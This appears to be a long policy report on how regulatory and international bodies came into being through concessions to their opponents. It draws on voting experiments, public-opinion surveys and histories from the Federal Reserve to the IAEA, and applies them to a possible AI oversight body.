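Without the inspectorate, each firm earns more by being dirty, whatever the other does, so both are dirty and earn 4. The inspectorate makes being clean the better choice for each firm, so both are clean and earn 9. Yet for any given pair of choices, each firm earns less with the inspectorate than without it. A firm that expects its rival to stay dirty under the inspectorate therefore expects to earn 1 with it and 4 without it, and votes no.

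In the experiment, a majority voted against policies of this kind, which had direct costs but would have got the group out of a trap. A majority also supported policies that offered direct benefits but created a trap. Dal Bó and his co-authors showed that mistaken beliefs about other people's behaviour helped to cause these votes. The same error can therefore lead voters to reject a useful body or create a harmful one, so a proposal's popularity is weak evidence of its quality.

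This is close to Caplan's view that voters make systematic mistakes, but the mistake is narrower and easier to correct. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) changed the reform instead of trying to change voters' beliefs. They designed "priority policies", with incentives that make a reform attractive even to someone who wrongly expects others to carry on as before. A tax on the harmful behaviour won only 27.5 per cent support, although it would have made participants better off. Adding priority incentives raised support to 41.7 per cent, and a policy that used priority incentives alone got 70 per cent. Most of the increase came from participants who had the mistaken belief.

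To apply the principle to the two factories, suppose 4 of the 6 that a dirty firm pays goes to its clean rival. A firm that expects its rival to stay dirty now compares 4 with 5 and votes yes. Once the inspectorate exists, both firms are clean, so neither has to pay the compensation. This concession has an unusually small downside because it wins votes without weakening the body. But it only wins over firms that wrongly expect to lose from the inspectorate, and those that would really lose will still object.

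The experiment also gives a reason to offer trial periods, which would not help in Fernandez and Rodrik's model. If voters underestimate how others will respond, a trial lets them see the response. A sponsor would need to know whether opponents are making this mistake before offering a trial.

How a rule came about can affect how well it works. But groups that choose a rule may also obey it better because cooperative people are more likely to choose it. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman controlled for this by letting people vote on a rule and having a computer decide at random whether to follow or override the vote. They then compared people who had voted the same way and were under the same rule, which either their group had chosen or the computer had imposed. The rule produced more cooperation when the group had chosen it.

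In the models, a concession is worth making only if it wins a vote the sponsor needs. This result suggests another benefit, which is that people who had a say may comply more willingly later. It is less clear that a firm's managers would feel bound by a law because their trade association had negotiated over it.

### What voters want from an agreement

Surveys reach the voters who elect the politicians who create these bodies. Their opinions matter because, as *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* explains, elected politicians may decline to fund an international effort if they expect opposition at home, even when its benefits far exceed its costs. In Putnam's terms, the surveys help show how large a country's win-set is.

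Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, asked people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about hypothetical climate agreements. They randomly varied the agreements' features, including the cost, how countries would share it, the number of countries taking part, and the penalty for missing a target. A difference in support between agreements with and without a penalty therefore shows the penalty's effect.

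Support was higher when an agreement cost less, shared the costs according to a familiar principle of fairness, included more countries, and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. People in all four countries responded to these features in similar ways, although some countries were keener on climate action than others. In the United States, a more popular set of features raised support from 29 to 47 per cent, a large increase but still short of a majority.

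The preference for wide membership matches what the players in Amsterdam did. The preference for sanctions is more surprising, because Downs and colleagues expected political leaders to avoid severe penalties in case they wanted to protect an industry themselves one day. If voters like at least mild penalties, the resistance probably comes more from governments and the groups that lobby them than from the public. However, respondents may have been imagining sanctions on other countries rather than their own.

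Other countries' participation can also make a purely domestic policy more popular. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* reports an April 2019 survey of 2,000 adults in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The survey asked about a domestic carbon tax and varied whether the respondent's country would introduce it alone or with others. Support was higher when other countries would introduce one too.

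In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) tested whether people support the agreement less when they learn that other countries have broken their commitments. Among about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States, this information did little to reduce support, even though respondents had strong preferences about how to design an agreement and how much other countries should contribute.

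By contrast, the Amsterdam players gave up their own gains rather than let one person stay out. Perhaps people are pickier about founding a body than about keeping an existing one. Or perhaps it is easy to express loyalty in a survey, where respondents give up nothing. Either way, a sponsor should worry more about absent members while the treaty is under negotiation than after it is in force.

Supporters of an AI oversight body could run the same kind of test. They could vary whether taxpayers or developers fund it, whether China belongs to it, and whether its inspectors could halt the training of a model or only publish a report. Voters' answers would show which concessions would lose little public support. For example, if voters cared about inspections but not about which department housed the inspectors, a sponsor could compromise on the department.

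### When somebody argues back

Most of these games don't include lobbying, and respondents don't see advertisements against the hypothetical treaties. In the 1978 fight over the consumer agency, business groups relied mainly on lobbying and advertising. A design that wins 60 per cent support in a survey may lose some of it after a year of public criticism about red tape.

*How interest groups influence public opinion* gives some idea of what such a campaign could do. It concludes overall that arguments matter more than their sources. In an experiment on a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States, respondents read arguments from different groups. Knowing which group had made an argument had almost no effect on them, whether the argument was strong or weak. In a second experiment, on the Paris climate agreement, groups took a side, sometimes an unexpected one,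 without giving arguments.

If so, hostile lobbyists can move public opinion, but they need a good argument, and exposing who paid for it may not reverse its effect. But much lobbying never involves the public. The ten firms in the earlier example would do better to spend their $1 million on a few committee members than on persuading ten million people, and a survey of voters would not detect that.

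### American opinion on AI

American voters in late 2026 are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI development was too fast, and only 8 per cent said it was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll reported by Our World in Data, 73 per cent were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a November NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

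The wording of each question limits what a sponsor can conclude from the answers. A person who answers "too fast" might want a licensing agency, a temporary ban, or no government action at all. The Quinnipiac figure combines people who are very concerned with people who are only somewhat concerned, and the second group may never act on their concern. The exit poll grouped AI with data centres, so it would also have counted voters who were angry about nearby construction or higher electricity bills but had no opinion about advanced AI.

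Lau and colleagues think voters have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, but say it is unclear what form the effort will take. That seems a fair reading. None of the three questions mentioned a governance body, its cost, or its powers, and the climate surveys show that changing such details can move support by nearly twenty points.

Even a clear majority for a specific body might not be enough, as the consumer agency's supporters found. Poll respondents can support a new agency without giving it any time or money. Of the three results, the exit poll comes closest to measuring willingness to act, since its respondents had already voted. Voters do not report their own reasons very reliably, but that may not matter to legislators. The exit poll gives legislators reason to fear that a challenger will use their votes on AI against them, which is how Nader's labels worked.

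## Histories of how US agencies were bargained into existence

Legislators who fear the voters may agree to create a new agency, but the bankers, employers or admirals who expect to lose from it will still want a say in its powers. Histories of several American agencies record what these opponents asked for and what they got.

### The Federal Reserve, 1913

The United States had two central banks in its early decades, but the second one's charter expired in 1836 and Congress did not create another until 1913. In the early 1900s, country banks kept part of their reserves with banks in larger cities, which kept part of theirs with banks in New York, Chicago and St Louis. When country banks withdrew cash in the crop-selling season, the city banks withdrew their own reserves in turn, which put heavy pressure on the New York banks. A banking panic in 1907 convinced many Americans that the arrangement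 was out of date. *Historical Beginnings... The Federal Reserve* (Johnson 2010) is the fullest account here. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston published it, and it is favorable to the founders, but it is precise about who conceded what.

In 1911 Senator Nelson Aldrich, a Republican close to the large banks, proposed a single National Reserve Association with branches across the country. Bankers would have held the great majority of seats on its board. They had a fair claim to those seats, since they understood banking and most politicians did not. But many farmers and small businesses already thought Wall Street had too much power. William Jennings Bryan, three times the Democratic candidate for president, said the plan would give big bankers complete control. The plan attracted little public support.

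After Woodrow Wilson won the presidency in 1912, Representative Carter Glass brought him a plan for twenty or more privately controlled regional reserve banks. Glass disliked the idea of a central board, according to Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law*, but Wilson wanted one. William Jennings Bryan, now Secretary of State, insisted that only the government should control the board, and Wilson needed the votes of Bryan's rural followers. Bryan also wanted the government to issue the currency. Wilson agreed to full government control of the board but met the currency demand only in name. The regional banks would still issue the notes against gold and their own commercial assets, and the law would declare the notes to be obligations of the United States.

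Wilson then met the bankers and agreed to retire their old banknotes gradually, which protected their investment in the bonds that backed the notes. He also gave the regional banks more say over the interest rate they charged and accepted an advisory council of bankers. The lawyer Louis Brandeis had warned him that concessions to big business would be futile, and the American Bankers Association still denounced the bill as socialistic and un-American. A growing minority of bankers supported it, but it is unclear from the record whether the concessions won them over.

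Some rural Democrats held out for a ban on interlocking directorates, in which the same people sit on the boards of several banks. Wilson promised to put one in a later antitrust bill. This created a commitment problem, since he could have dropped the promise once he had his central bank. They accepted anyway, perhaps because Bryan vouched for it and Wilson would need their votes again, and the Clayton Act of 1914 did ban some of these directorates. The House passed the banking bill by 287 votes to 85. In the Senate it beat a rival plan for one government-controlled bank by only 44 to 41.

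The Federal Reserve Act called for between eight and twelve regional banks and left a committee of officials to choose the cities. More than 40 cities applied. New York's financiers wanted their bank to hold about half of the system's capital, but many bankers elsewhere who had supported Aldrich's plan for a single institution now wanted a reserve bank in their own city. The committee chose twelve cities.

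The compromise left the board and the regional banks sharing authority without settling which was in charge. During the Depression, regional banks could decline to join in bond purchases meant to put money into the economy. In March 1933, the Chicago reserve bank refused to lend to the New York reserve bank, which was running short of gold. The Banking Act of 1935 corrected the flaw after 22 years by giving the board seven of the twelve votes on the committee that decides such purchases and requiring the regional banks to comply. Economists still argue over how much of the Depression's damage the flaw caused, because a united board with the same mistaken ideas might have done no better.

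Foster and Warren's *From classical to progressive liberalism* (2024) gives a more favourable account of why reformers of this period chose agencies. In their model, farmers and workers could join with educated city liberals to regulate business, and both groups would gain. But regulation would also strengthen the farmers and workers, who might then pass laws the liberals feared, so the liberals stay out. An agency staffed by professionals makes it safe for the liberals to join, because it adds an influential third party whose views are close to their own. Moe treats such structures as inefficient, but in this model the agency solves a commitment problem and leaves both partners better off. The argument seems to suit the early railway commission better than the Federal Reserve, since Bryan's followers preferred control by elected politicians to control by experts.

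### The security agencies of 1947

The Second World War forced the American army and navy to train, equip and transport huge forces together, which exposed how badly the two departments coordinated. President Truman wanted to unify them. The army was in favour, but the navy feared losing its aircraft to a new air force and its Marine Corps to the army. The State, War, Navy and Justice departments also had their own intelligence staffs, which a central intelligence agency would threaten.

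The navy's objections were partly selfish, but they also had merit. If one chief of staff spoke for all the services, a president might never hear the argument against a bad plan. Intelligence officers who work for a fleet also know its needs better than a distant agency does.

The National Security Act of 1947 gave the objectors most of what they wanted. The services kept their separate departments under a Secretary of Defense who had little authority and few staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were a committee of the service heads, with no chairman and at most 100 staff officers. The Marines got their functions written into the statute, and a National Defense University history credits them with deft "politics of survival". The new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was supposed to coordinate intelligence, but the law let the departments keep collecting and evaluating their own. Green's *Today's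 'First Line of Defense'*, a 1961 article in an air force magazine, called the act a limited victory for unification and noted that the navy was still leading the opposition.

In *Flawed by Design* (1999), the political scientist Amy Zegart built a theory on this episode. She argues that navy opposition crippled the Joint Chiefs from the outset, and that the four departments denied the CIA the legal authority it needed for its assigned role. The National Security Council, which advises the president, was an accidental by-product of the compromise. Moe had put interest groups outside government at the centre of agency design, but Zegart argues that they matter much less in national security, where few of them are organised, much of the information is secret, and legislators win few votes by taking an interest. The president and the existing departments therefore do most of the fighting over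 how agencies are designed.

The departments were "political losers" in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, which supports Zegart's argument. But her evidence is narrower than it looks, because one statute shaped all three bodies, which makes them closer to one bargain than to three. Congress also played a part, since the navy and the Marines relied on supporters there.

James Forrestal had led the resistance as Secretary of the Navy. Truman made him the first Secretary of Defense, and within about a year Forrestal was asking for stronger powers. Congress granted some in 1949 and created a chairman for the Joint Chiefs. But Zegart judges that the chiefs remained ineffective for nearly forty years, until a 1986 law made the chairman the president's principal military adviser. The National Security Council did much better because presidents had a use for it and could expand it without the navy's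 consent. Several built up its staff through loopholes in the act.

### OSHA and the CPSC

Moe's main examples come from the early 1970s, when unions and consumer groups had become strong enough to demand new regulators and business could still bargain over them.

In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson told Congress that accidents at work killed more than 14,000 Americans a year and injured 2.2 million. State safety laws were patchy, and states with strict ones tended to lose industry to the others. MacLaury, in *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, describes a dispute that would have suited Zegart's theory. The Labor Department and the health department both wanted to run a national programme, and by late 1966 their joint task force was deadlocked. In 1967 the public learned that almost a hundred uranium miners had died of lung cancer. The Secretary of Labor imposed a radiation standard on his own authority,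 and the president's budget office then backed the Labor Department's plan for the wider programme. (MacLaury was the Labor Department's historian, so the health department's side may have got less attention.)

Johnson's bill would have let the Secretary of Labor write the standards, enforce them and send in inspectors without warning. Unions supported it, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, arguing that a federal "crash program" would undermine the states. The Labor Department weakened its own case by publishing a booklet of gory accident photographs, many of which turned out to be 20 or 30 years old. The bill never came to a vote.

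President Nixon tried again in 1969 with a bill that created a five-member board to set and enforce standards, leaving the Labor Department only the inspections. The bill also exempted small employers, delayed the start by three years and penalised only wilful, flagrant violations. The Chamber of Commerce now supported the bill, mainly because of the board but also because business had accepted that some law was inevitable. The unions opposed it completely.

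Nixon's version came within two votes of replacing the union-backed bill in the Senate. With the chamber so evenly split, Senator Jacob Javits offered a compromise in which the Secretary of Labor would set and enforce the standards, but a separate commission would hear employers' appeals. The House passed a bill closer to Nixon's. Committee chairmen who sympathised with the unions then chose the members who would merge the two bills, and these members kept the Senate bill almost unchanged. Their one significant concession was dropping the Secretary's power to close a plant where workers were in imminent danger.

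The 1970 act therefore split the work among three bodies, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lists in its anniversary history. OSHA sets and enforces standards, a research institute studies hazards, and an independent commission rules on penalties that employers contest. In *The Split-Enforcement Model*, Johnson (1986) called separating judging from enforcing "relatively novel". Moe blamed business for the fragmentation but, according to Wikisum, he also blamed the unions, which had added "awkward" mechanisms to force the agency to act because they feared a later government would be hostile.

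Moe is probably too hard on the appeals commission. An employer facing a fine has a decent claim to a judge who doesn't work for the inspector, and the commission acts only when someone contests a penalty. Levin, in *Politics and Polarity*, reported in 1979 that OSHA's supporters wanted more standards, inspectors and fines, while its detractors accused it of enforcing petty rules unrelated to real hazards. But some of OSHA's troubles had little to do with the 1970 bargain, and a unified agency would have faced them too. Employers ran a well-funded campaign against OSHA through the 1970s, and three presidents in a row pressed it to weigh the cost of its rules.

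The design did more obvious harm at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The Senate Commerce Committee heard that incidents involving consumer products injured 20 million Americans a year and killed 30,000. Congress responded in 1972 by creating a commission with authority over virtually every consumer product in use (Kelman 1974, *Regulation by the numbers*). But the commission had to invite outsiders to offer to draft a safety standard rather than simply write one itself. The law originally gave the chosen outsider 150 days to draft the standard unless the commission found good cause for a different period, according to statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile.

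Weingast (1978), one of the three scholars who wrote as McNollgast, found that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had issued only two standards under its founding act in four years, for swimming-pool slides and architectural glass. He argued that Congress had deliberately made the commission responsive to both consumer groups and manufacturers. Consumer groups could draft strict standards, but manufacturers could also draft standards and might design them to shut out competitors. Weingast warned that if consumer groups stopped taking part, the process would come to favour manufacturers even if the law stayed the same.

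Business also won protection against bad publicity. The commission must notify a manufacturer before releasing safety information that identifies the company. Public Citizen's *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) argues that this requirement delays critical warnings. A manufacturer could fairly reply that a mistaken warning can ruin a product before anyone corrects it. In 1981 Congress abolished the outside-drafting procedure but told the commission to rely on industry's voluntary standards where they were adequate.

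### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2010

Three decades after the House rejected their consumer office, consumer campaigners got a federal agency with real powers, although it covered only financial products. Before the 2008 crash, several regulators shared the job of protecting borrowers, but their main concern was whether banks stayed solvent. The Obama administration proposed a separate agency to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. Banks and the Chamber of Commerce argued that a regulator with no responsibility for the financial health of banks would make credit more expensive and harder to get.

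Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in July 2010, with concessions that divided its opponents. Banks with assets of $10 billion or less, the great majority, had to follow the bureau's rules but kept their existing examiners. Congress exempted most car dealers from its authority after dealers in every congressional district argued that they only arranged loans supplied by others and had not caused the crash. Congress also placed the bureau inside the Federal Reserve instead of making it a standalone agency, and let a council of other regulators overturn, by a two-thirds vote, a rule that endangered the financial system.

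The bureau's location inside the Federal Reserve turned out to help it. The Fed could not overrule the bureau, which was funded from the Fed's earnings, up to a cap, without an annual vote in Congress. The president could dismiss its single director only for cause during a five-year term. Moe's theory predicts that people who fear losing the next election will create protections like these.

Opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau kept bargaining after the law creating it passed. In 2011, 44 Republican senators announced that they would confirm no director until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the bureau's budget, and the Senate did not confirm one until 2013. The Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding in 2024, but it had ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the director at will. This allowed a new president to replace the bureau's entire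 leadership immediately, and President Trump fired its Democratic director in 2025. A board might not have prevented this, since Trump also removed three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission that year, and the Supreme Court let the removals take effect while the case continued.

The administration set out to close the bureau. It first planned to dismiss up to 90 per cent of the staff. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let it cut about two-thirds at once and sent the case back to the trial judge (Cai 2026, *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*). The administration also tried to cut off the bureau's funding, using a new legal opinion that narrowed which Federal Reserve funds the bureau could use. *Judge rebuffs Trump administration's latest attempt to shut down consumer protection watchdog* (Sneed 2025) describes the first ruling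 against this theory. The bureau then asked for $145 million for one quarter (Asianet Newsable 2026, *US CFPB Asks $145M From Fed To Carry Out Its Authorities*). A California judge rejected the theory in March, according to *A Win for Consumers* (2026) by NCRC, one of the plaintiffs. By September a third judge had agreed (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

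The weakness in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding was that its director has to request it. The 2010 law was designed to keep Congress from withholding the money, but it did less to guard against a director who didn't want it. Congress could also still lower the cap on the bureau's funding, and in 2025 it cut the cap by nearly half.

In late 2026 the bureau still exists and has money, but it does much less. In the year to June it began one public enforcement action, ended 16 standing orders against companies and closed about 40 per cent of its pending investigations (National Law Review, *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*, 2026). Its leaders say they now concentrate on identifiable victims and prefer voluntary repayment to lawsuits. In their best example, a company called Bilt repaid more than $250,000 to over 2,000 customers, or roughly $125 each,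 without a lengthy investigation. Critics see this approach as a gift to the financial industry. In September a Senate committee approved Trump's nominee for director, Brian Johnson, on a party-line vote (Williams, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*, 2026).

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but they do not control who runs the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), by the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests that the bureau could regain its former stature in January 2029. Meanwhile, the firm sees private lawyers organising to bring the cases that the bureau has dropped, and lenders may come to miss having a single federal regulator.

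### Which concessions did the damage

| Body | Concession | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Regional banks share authority with the board | Divided control until 1935 |
| Joint Chiefs | Service heads run it, with a small staff | Weak joint advice until 1986 |
| CIA | Departments keep their own intelligence work | Little authority to coordinate |
| OSHA | Separate commission hears appeals | Extra step in contested cases |
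| CPSC | Outsiders draft the standards | Two standards in four years |
| CFPB | Car dealers exempt, small banks keep their examiners | Gaps in coverage, full powers elsewhere |

The most harmful concessions gave opponents a role in the body's everyday decisions. The navy could obstruct the Joint Chiefs on any question that affected the navy, and the CPSC could hardly begin a standard without an outsider to draft it. By McNollgast's reasoning, these concessions made every decision harder, including the ones nobody objected to. An exemption does more limited harm. Car buyers lost some protection through the 2010 exemption, but it did not slow the bureau's investigations of credit card companies.

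Wilson gave up almost no control by conceding on the wording of the notes and the bankers' council, because neither concession gave anyone a vote. The concessions may also have gained him little, at least from the bankers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's exemption for small banks was probably the best bargain, since it removed a reason for thousands of local banks to fight alongside the large ones. But some exemptions would defeat an agency's purpose. If the law had exempted mortgage lenders, the bureau could not have dealt with the main abuse that led to its creation.

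The CFPB's sponsors conceded little that mattered and protected it about as well as they knew how, but by 2026 a president who wanted it gone had still brought most of its public enforcement to a halt. The protections helped keep the bureau in existence, because its opponents could not simply cut off its funds, but those protections could not make an unwilling director enforce the law.

### What a crisis can do

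Most of these bodies followed a crisis, but the delay varied. The CFPB was created within two years of the 2008 crash, and the Federal Reserve six years after the Panic of 1907. A 1968 mine explosion in West Virginia led to a coal-safety law the next year, but the general workplace safety bill did not become law until the end of 1970. The CPSC followed a commission's count of injuries rather than any single disaster.

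A crisis seems to weaken the status quo more than it determines the design of a new body. Aldrich and Glass both responded to the panic of 1907, but their plans put different people in charge. Once the Chamber of Commerce thought a workplace law was inevitable, it accepted one and concentrated on the terms. When opponents no longer expect to prevent a new body from being created, its sponsor can refuse concessions that would disable it.

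Later failures also helped prompt Congress to fix weak designs. It strengthened the Federal Reserve's board after the banking collapse of the early 1930s, and the Joint Chiefs' chairman after a failed hostage rescue in Iran and other botched operations. Waiting for a failure is a poor plan for a safety regulator, because that failure may be the accident the regulator was meant to prevent.

### The agencies that never existed

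These cases all ended with a new body, so we can learn very little from them about a proposal's chance of success. Suppose that sponsors propose 100 agencies, 50 of them soon after a crisis, and Congress creates 10 of those 50 and 2 of the others. Then 80 per cent of the proposals made after a crisis failed. But a historian who studies only the 12 agencies that exist will find that 10 of them, or 83 per cent, followed a crisis, and may conclude that a crisis nearly guarantees success. Nor can the historian tell from those 12 how many agencies were proposed, because the same 12 could have come from 1,000 proposals.

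The same problem affects any lesson about concessions. The sponsors of each of these bodies gave something up, but so did the sponsors of the consumer office that the House rejected in 1978. Testing whether compromise improves the odds of adoption would require comparing sponsors who compromised with similar sponsors who refused, including those who failed. Some failures appear in these histories, such as the Aldrich plan and Lyndon Johnson's safety bill, but mainly because a later version passed. Statistics on how long agencies survive also omit failed proposals, because they start counting when an agency is created.

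Records of failed bills would be a better place to start studying why designs aren't adopted than histories of agencies that were created, and Congress has kept many such records. Even these would leave out the designs that nobody introduced because everyone knew who would block them.

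## Histories of international bodies that succeeded and failed

Failed proposals for international bodies are easier to study than failed bills, because governments keep their drafts, cables and vote counts, and archives eventually release them. In several fields states also tried more than once, so historians can compare a proposal that failed with a similar one that was adopted. These comparisons are rough because the two attempts always differ in several ways, as with the two main attempts at nuclear control, which came before and after Stalin's death.

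### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The first resolution of the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose controls, and the US government had to decide what to offer it. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power programme, reported in March. It concluded that inspectors would not be enough if governments still ran their own nuclear industries. Fischer's history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this one of the report's most radical conclusions. The committee wanted an international authority to own or run anything that could produce material for a bomb, and to license and inspect the rest. The United States would destroy its bombs once the authority was working.

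President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a veteran presidential adviser, to present the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted him to defend American interests. Baruch kept most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which was already public, but added enforcement. Enforcement had been deliberately left out of the report to avoid suggesting that the Americans mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violators. The five permanent members of the Security Council, who can normally veto its decisions, would be unable to block that punishment.

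The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing the same steps in the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss inspection. He also rejected the loss of the veto. According to a contemporary report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, he argued that losing it would contradict the UN Charter and undermine the Security Council.

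Both governments had reason to worry about going first. Baruch's plan required the new authority to begin by surveying and taking control of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the Americans kept their bombs until the system worked. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to give up their bombs and then hope that the Soviet Union let inspectors in. American policy made this commitment problem worse. In July 1946 Congress banned the sharing of nuclear information, even for industry, until effective safeguards existed, and the United States, Britain and Canada were trying to buy up all the uranium they could.

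In the commission's final vote, in December 1946, ten of its twelve members supported a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the proposals from being adopted. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system of national reports and inspections. Fischer thinks it was broadly similar to the system most countries accepted twenty years later, except that it would also have covered the two superpowers. The Americans and their allies judged the Soviet proposal inadequate.

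The Soviet cables introduced in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that even a softer plan, without Baruch's veto clause, would have failed, although some Americans, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did think his proposals unrealistic. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned Molotov, the foreign minister, that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification at all. Within a month Stalin had approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he would have kept his veto. The Wilson Center concludes that he offered a reasoned alternative to keep the Americans from profiting politically from their monopoly, which does not mean that he wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he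 was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

Gromyko gave his account years later, but it matches what both governments did at the time. Companies and campaign groups played little part. Each great power preferred an arms race to depending on the other, and no side payment was large enough to change that.

### The IAEA gets started, 1953 to 1957

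By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs, and American companies had begun to fear losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians. That December President Eisenhower proposed a far more modest plan than Baruch's. The nuclear powers would donate some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for electricity, medicine and research. The US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) records his argument that the plan could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection.

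For most of 1954 the Soviet Union refused to discuss the agency unless the United States first renounced the use of nuclear weapons. Molotov also objected, correctly, that power reactors make bomb material as a by-product. In May 1954 Washington told Moscow that it would go ahead with or without Soviet help, and it later began drafting the agency's statute with seven friendly countries. By the end of November the Soviet government had dropped its condition, and in July 1955 it joined the talks and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235. This looks like Gruber's go-it-alone power, in which states join a body because it will exist anyway. But Stalin's successors were also easing relations with the West in other ways, so the American threat may not have been the reason they joined.

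By Fischer's account, a state that joined the agency had only one legal obligation, which was to pay its share of the costs. The agency applied safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting to check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons, only to states that took its help or asked for them. In return, members could expect materials, training and reactors at a time when people thought nuclear energy would transform the world. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The agency's sponsors therefore had something to offer poorer countries, and the plan didn't threaten either superpower's weapons.

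Seats on the governing board were harder to settle. The board would approve inspections and judge whether a state had broken the rules, rather than leaving this to the yearly conference of all members. The first American draft set aside most of the board's 16 seats for countries that supplied material or expertise. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Belgium replied that uranium producers had a right to seats because the agency could not exist without them. Israel commented that no other major international organisation chose its governing body by such a convoluted method.

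The twelve countries negotiating in Washington adjourned for four weeks of private talks before India proposed a formula that most of them could accept. The Americans and others insisted on two extra seats, which brought the board to 23.

| Seats | Who qualified | First holders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Most advanced in nuclear technology | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada |
| 5 | Most advanced in each region the first five left out | Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan, Australia |
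| 2 | Other uranium producers, taking turns | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| 1 | A supplier of technical help | Sweden |
| 10 | Elected by all members, seven of them by region | Argentina, Egypt, Italy and seven others |

Nine of the twelve negotiating countries got seats that were permanent in practice, and the other three would serve every other year. All twelve therefore had good reason to defend the formula at the full conference that autumn. The Philippines proposed replacing three of the reserved seats with elected ones, but dropped the proposal without a vote rather than put the agency at risk.

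Wadsworth (1956), the head of the American delegation, told the Secretary of State in a confidential report that the United States had "reluctantly departed" from its plan for a small board of contributors. But he also counted at least 13 members that would work with the United States on all important questions (his list has 14), so the Americans kept their majority without the formula. The Soviet Union could accept this because any serious violation would go to the Security Council, where it had a veto.

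### India's objections and the Senate's

India fought harder over inspection than over seats, and Wadsworth lists three of its objections. India wanted the right to inspect to come from an agreement with each country, which would have left the agency less to bargain with than a right written into its founding statute. It did not want to account for natural uranium. It also refused to let the agency take custody of plutonium that a country had recovered from used fuel and did not need for its reactors. The physicist Homi Bhabha complained that "23 gentlemen in Vienna" could dominate any state that accepted their help.

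India objected to the safeguards partly because inspection would fall mainly on the states that needed help. The superpowers would not have to open their own plants, and countries with their own uranium could do without the agency. India also pointed out that if safeguards followed the material through each new generation of fuel, a country that took help once might never be free of them. The Americans replied that without such rules the agency would be handing out the means to make bombs. That worry was well founded. India planned to use natural uranium in its CIRUS reactor, and it later used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

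The United States, Britain and Canada resisted most of India's changes. But India won a phrase limiting safeguards to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", which kept inspectors away from anything a country built without the agency's help. France and Switzerland worked out a compromise on the plutonium.

The treaty then needed the approval of the US Senate. Time reported that "Old Guard" Republicans called it a giveaway of atomic secrets and feared that Communist China would join and benefit. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957), a White House record, lists the answers officials planned to give. They would say that other countries would get the bomb anyway, and that the treaty at least provided a way to inspect them. They would add that the United States could direct its uranium to friendly countries, could leave if it disliked an amendment, and already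 had nuclear agreements with some countries but not all. Several of these answers were meant to reassure senators by stressing how little the agency could require of the United States.

In committee, senators settled for conditional membership. Time's *Foreign-Aid Victory* reported that the United States would have to withdraw if the agency ever adopted an amendment that the Senate rejected. The State Department protested, but the condition was a small concession for the votes because it left the agency's design intact. The statute took effect in July 1957.

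### How the agency's powers grew

When the IAEA was founded in 1957, it had few inspection powers, unlike the present-day agency that people usually have in mind when they propose an "IAEA for AI". It also never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had promised. Many members of Congress preferred that the United States supply reactors and fuel directly, so that they could decide which countries got them. The agency still provided technical assistance worth about $60 million a year by the mid-1990s, but the original main attraction of joining had largely disappeared.

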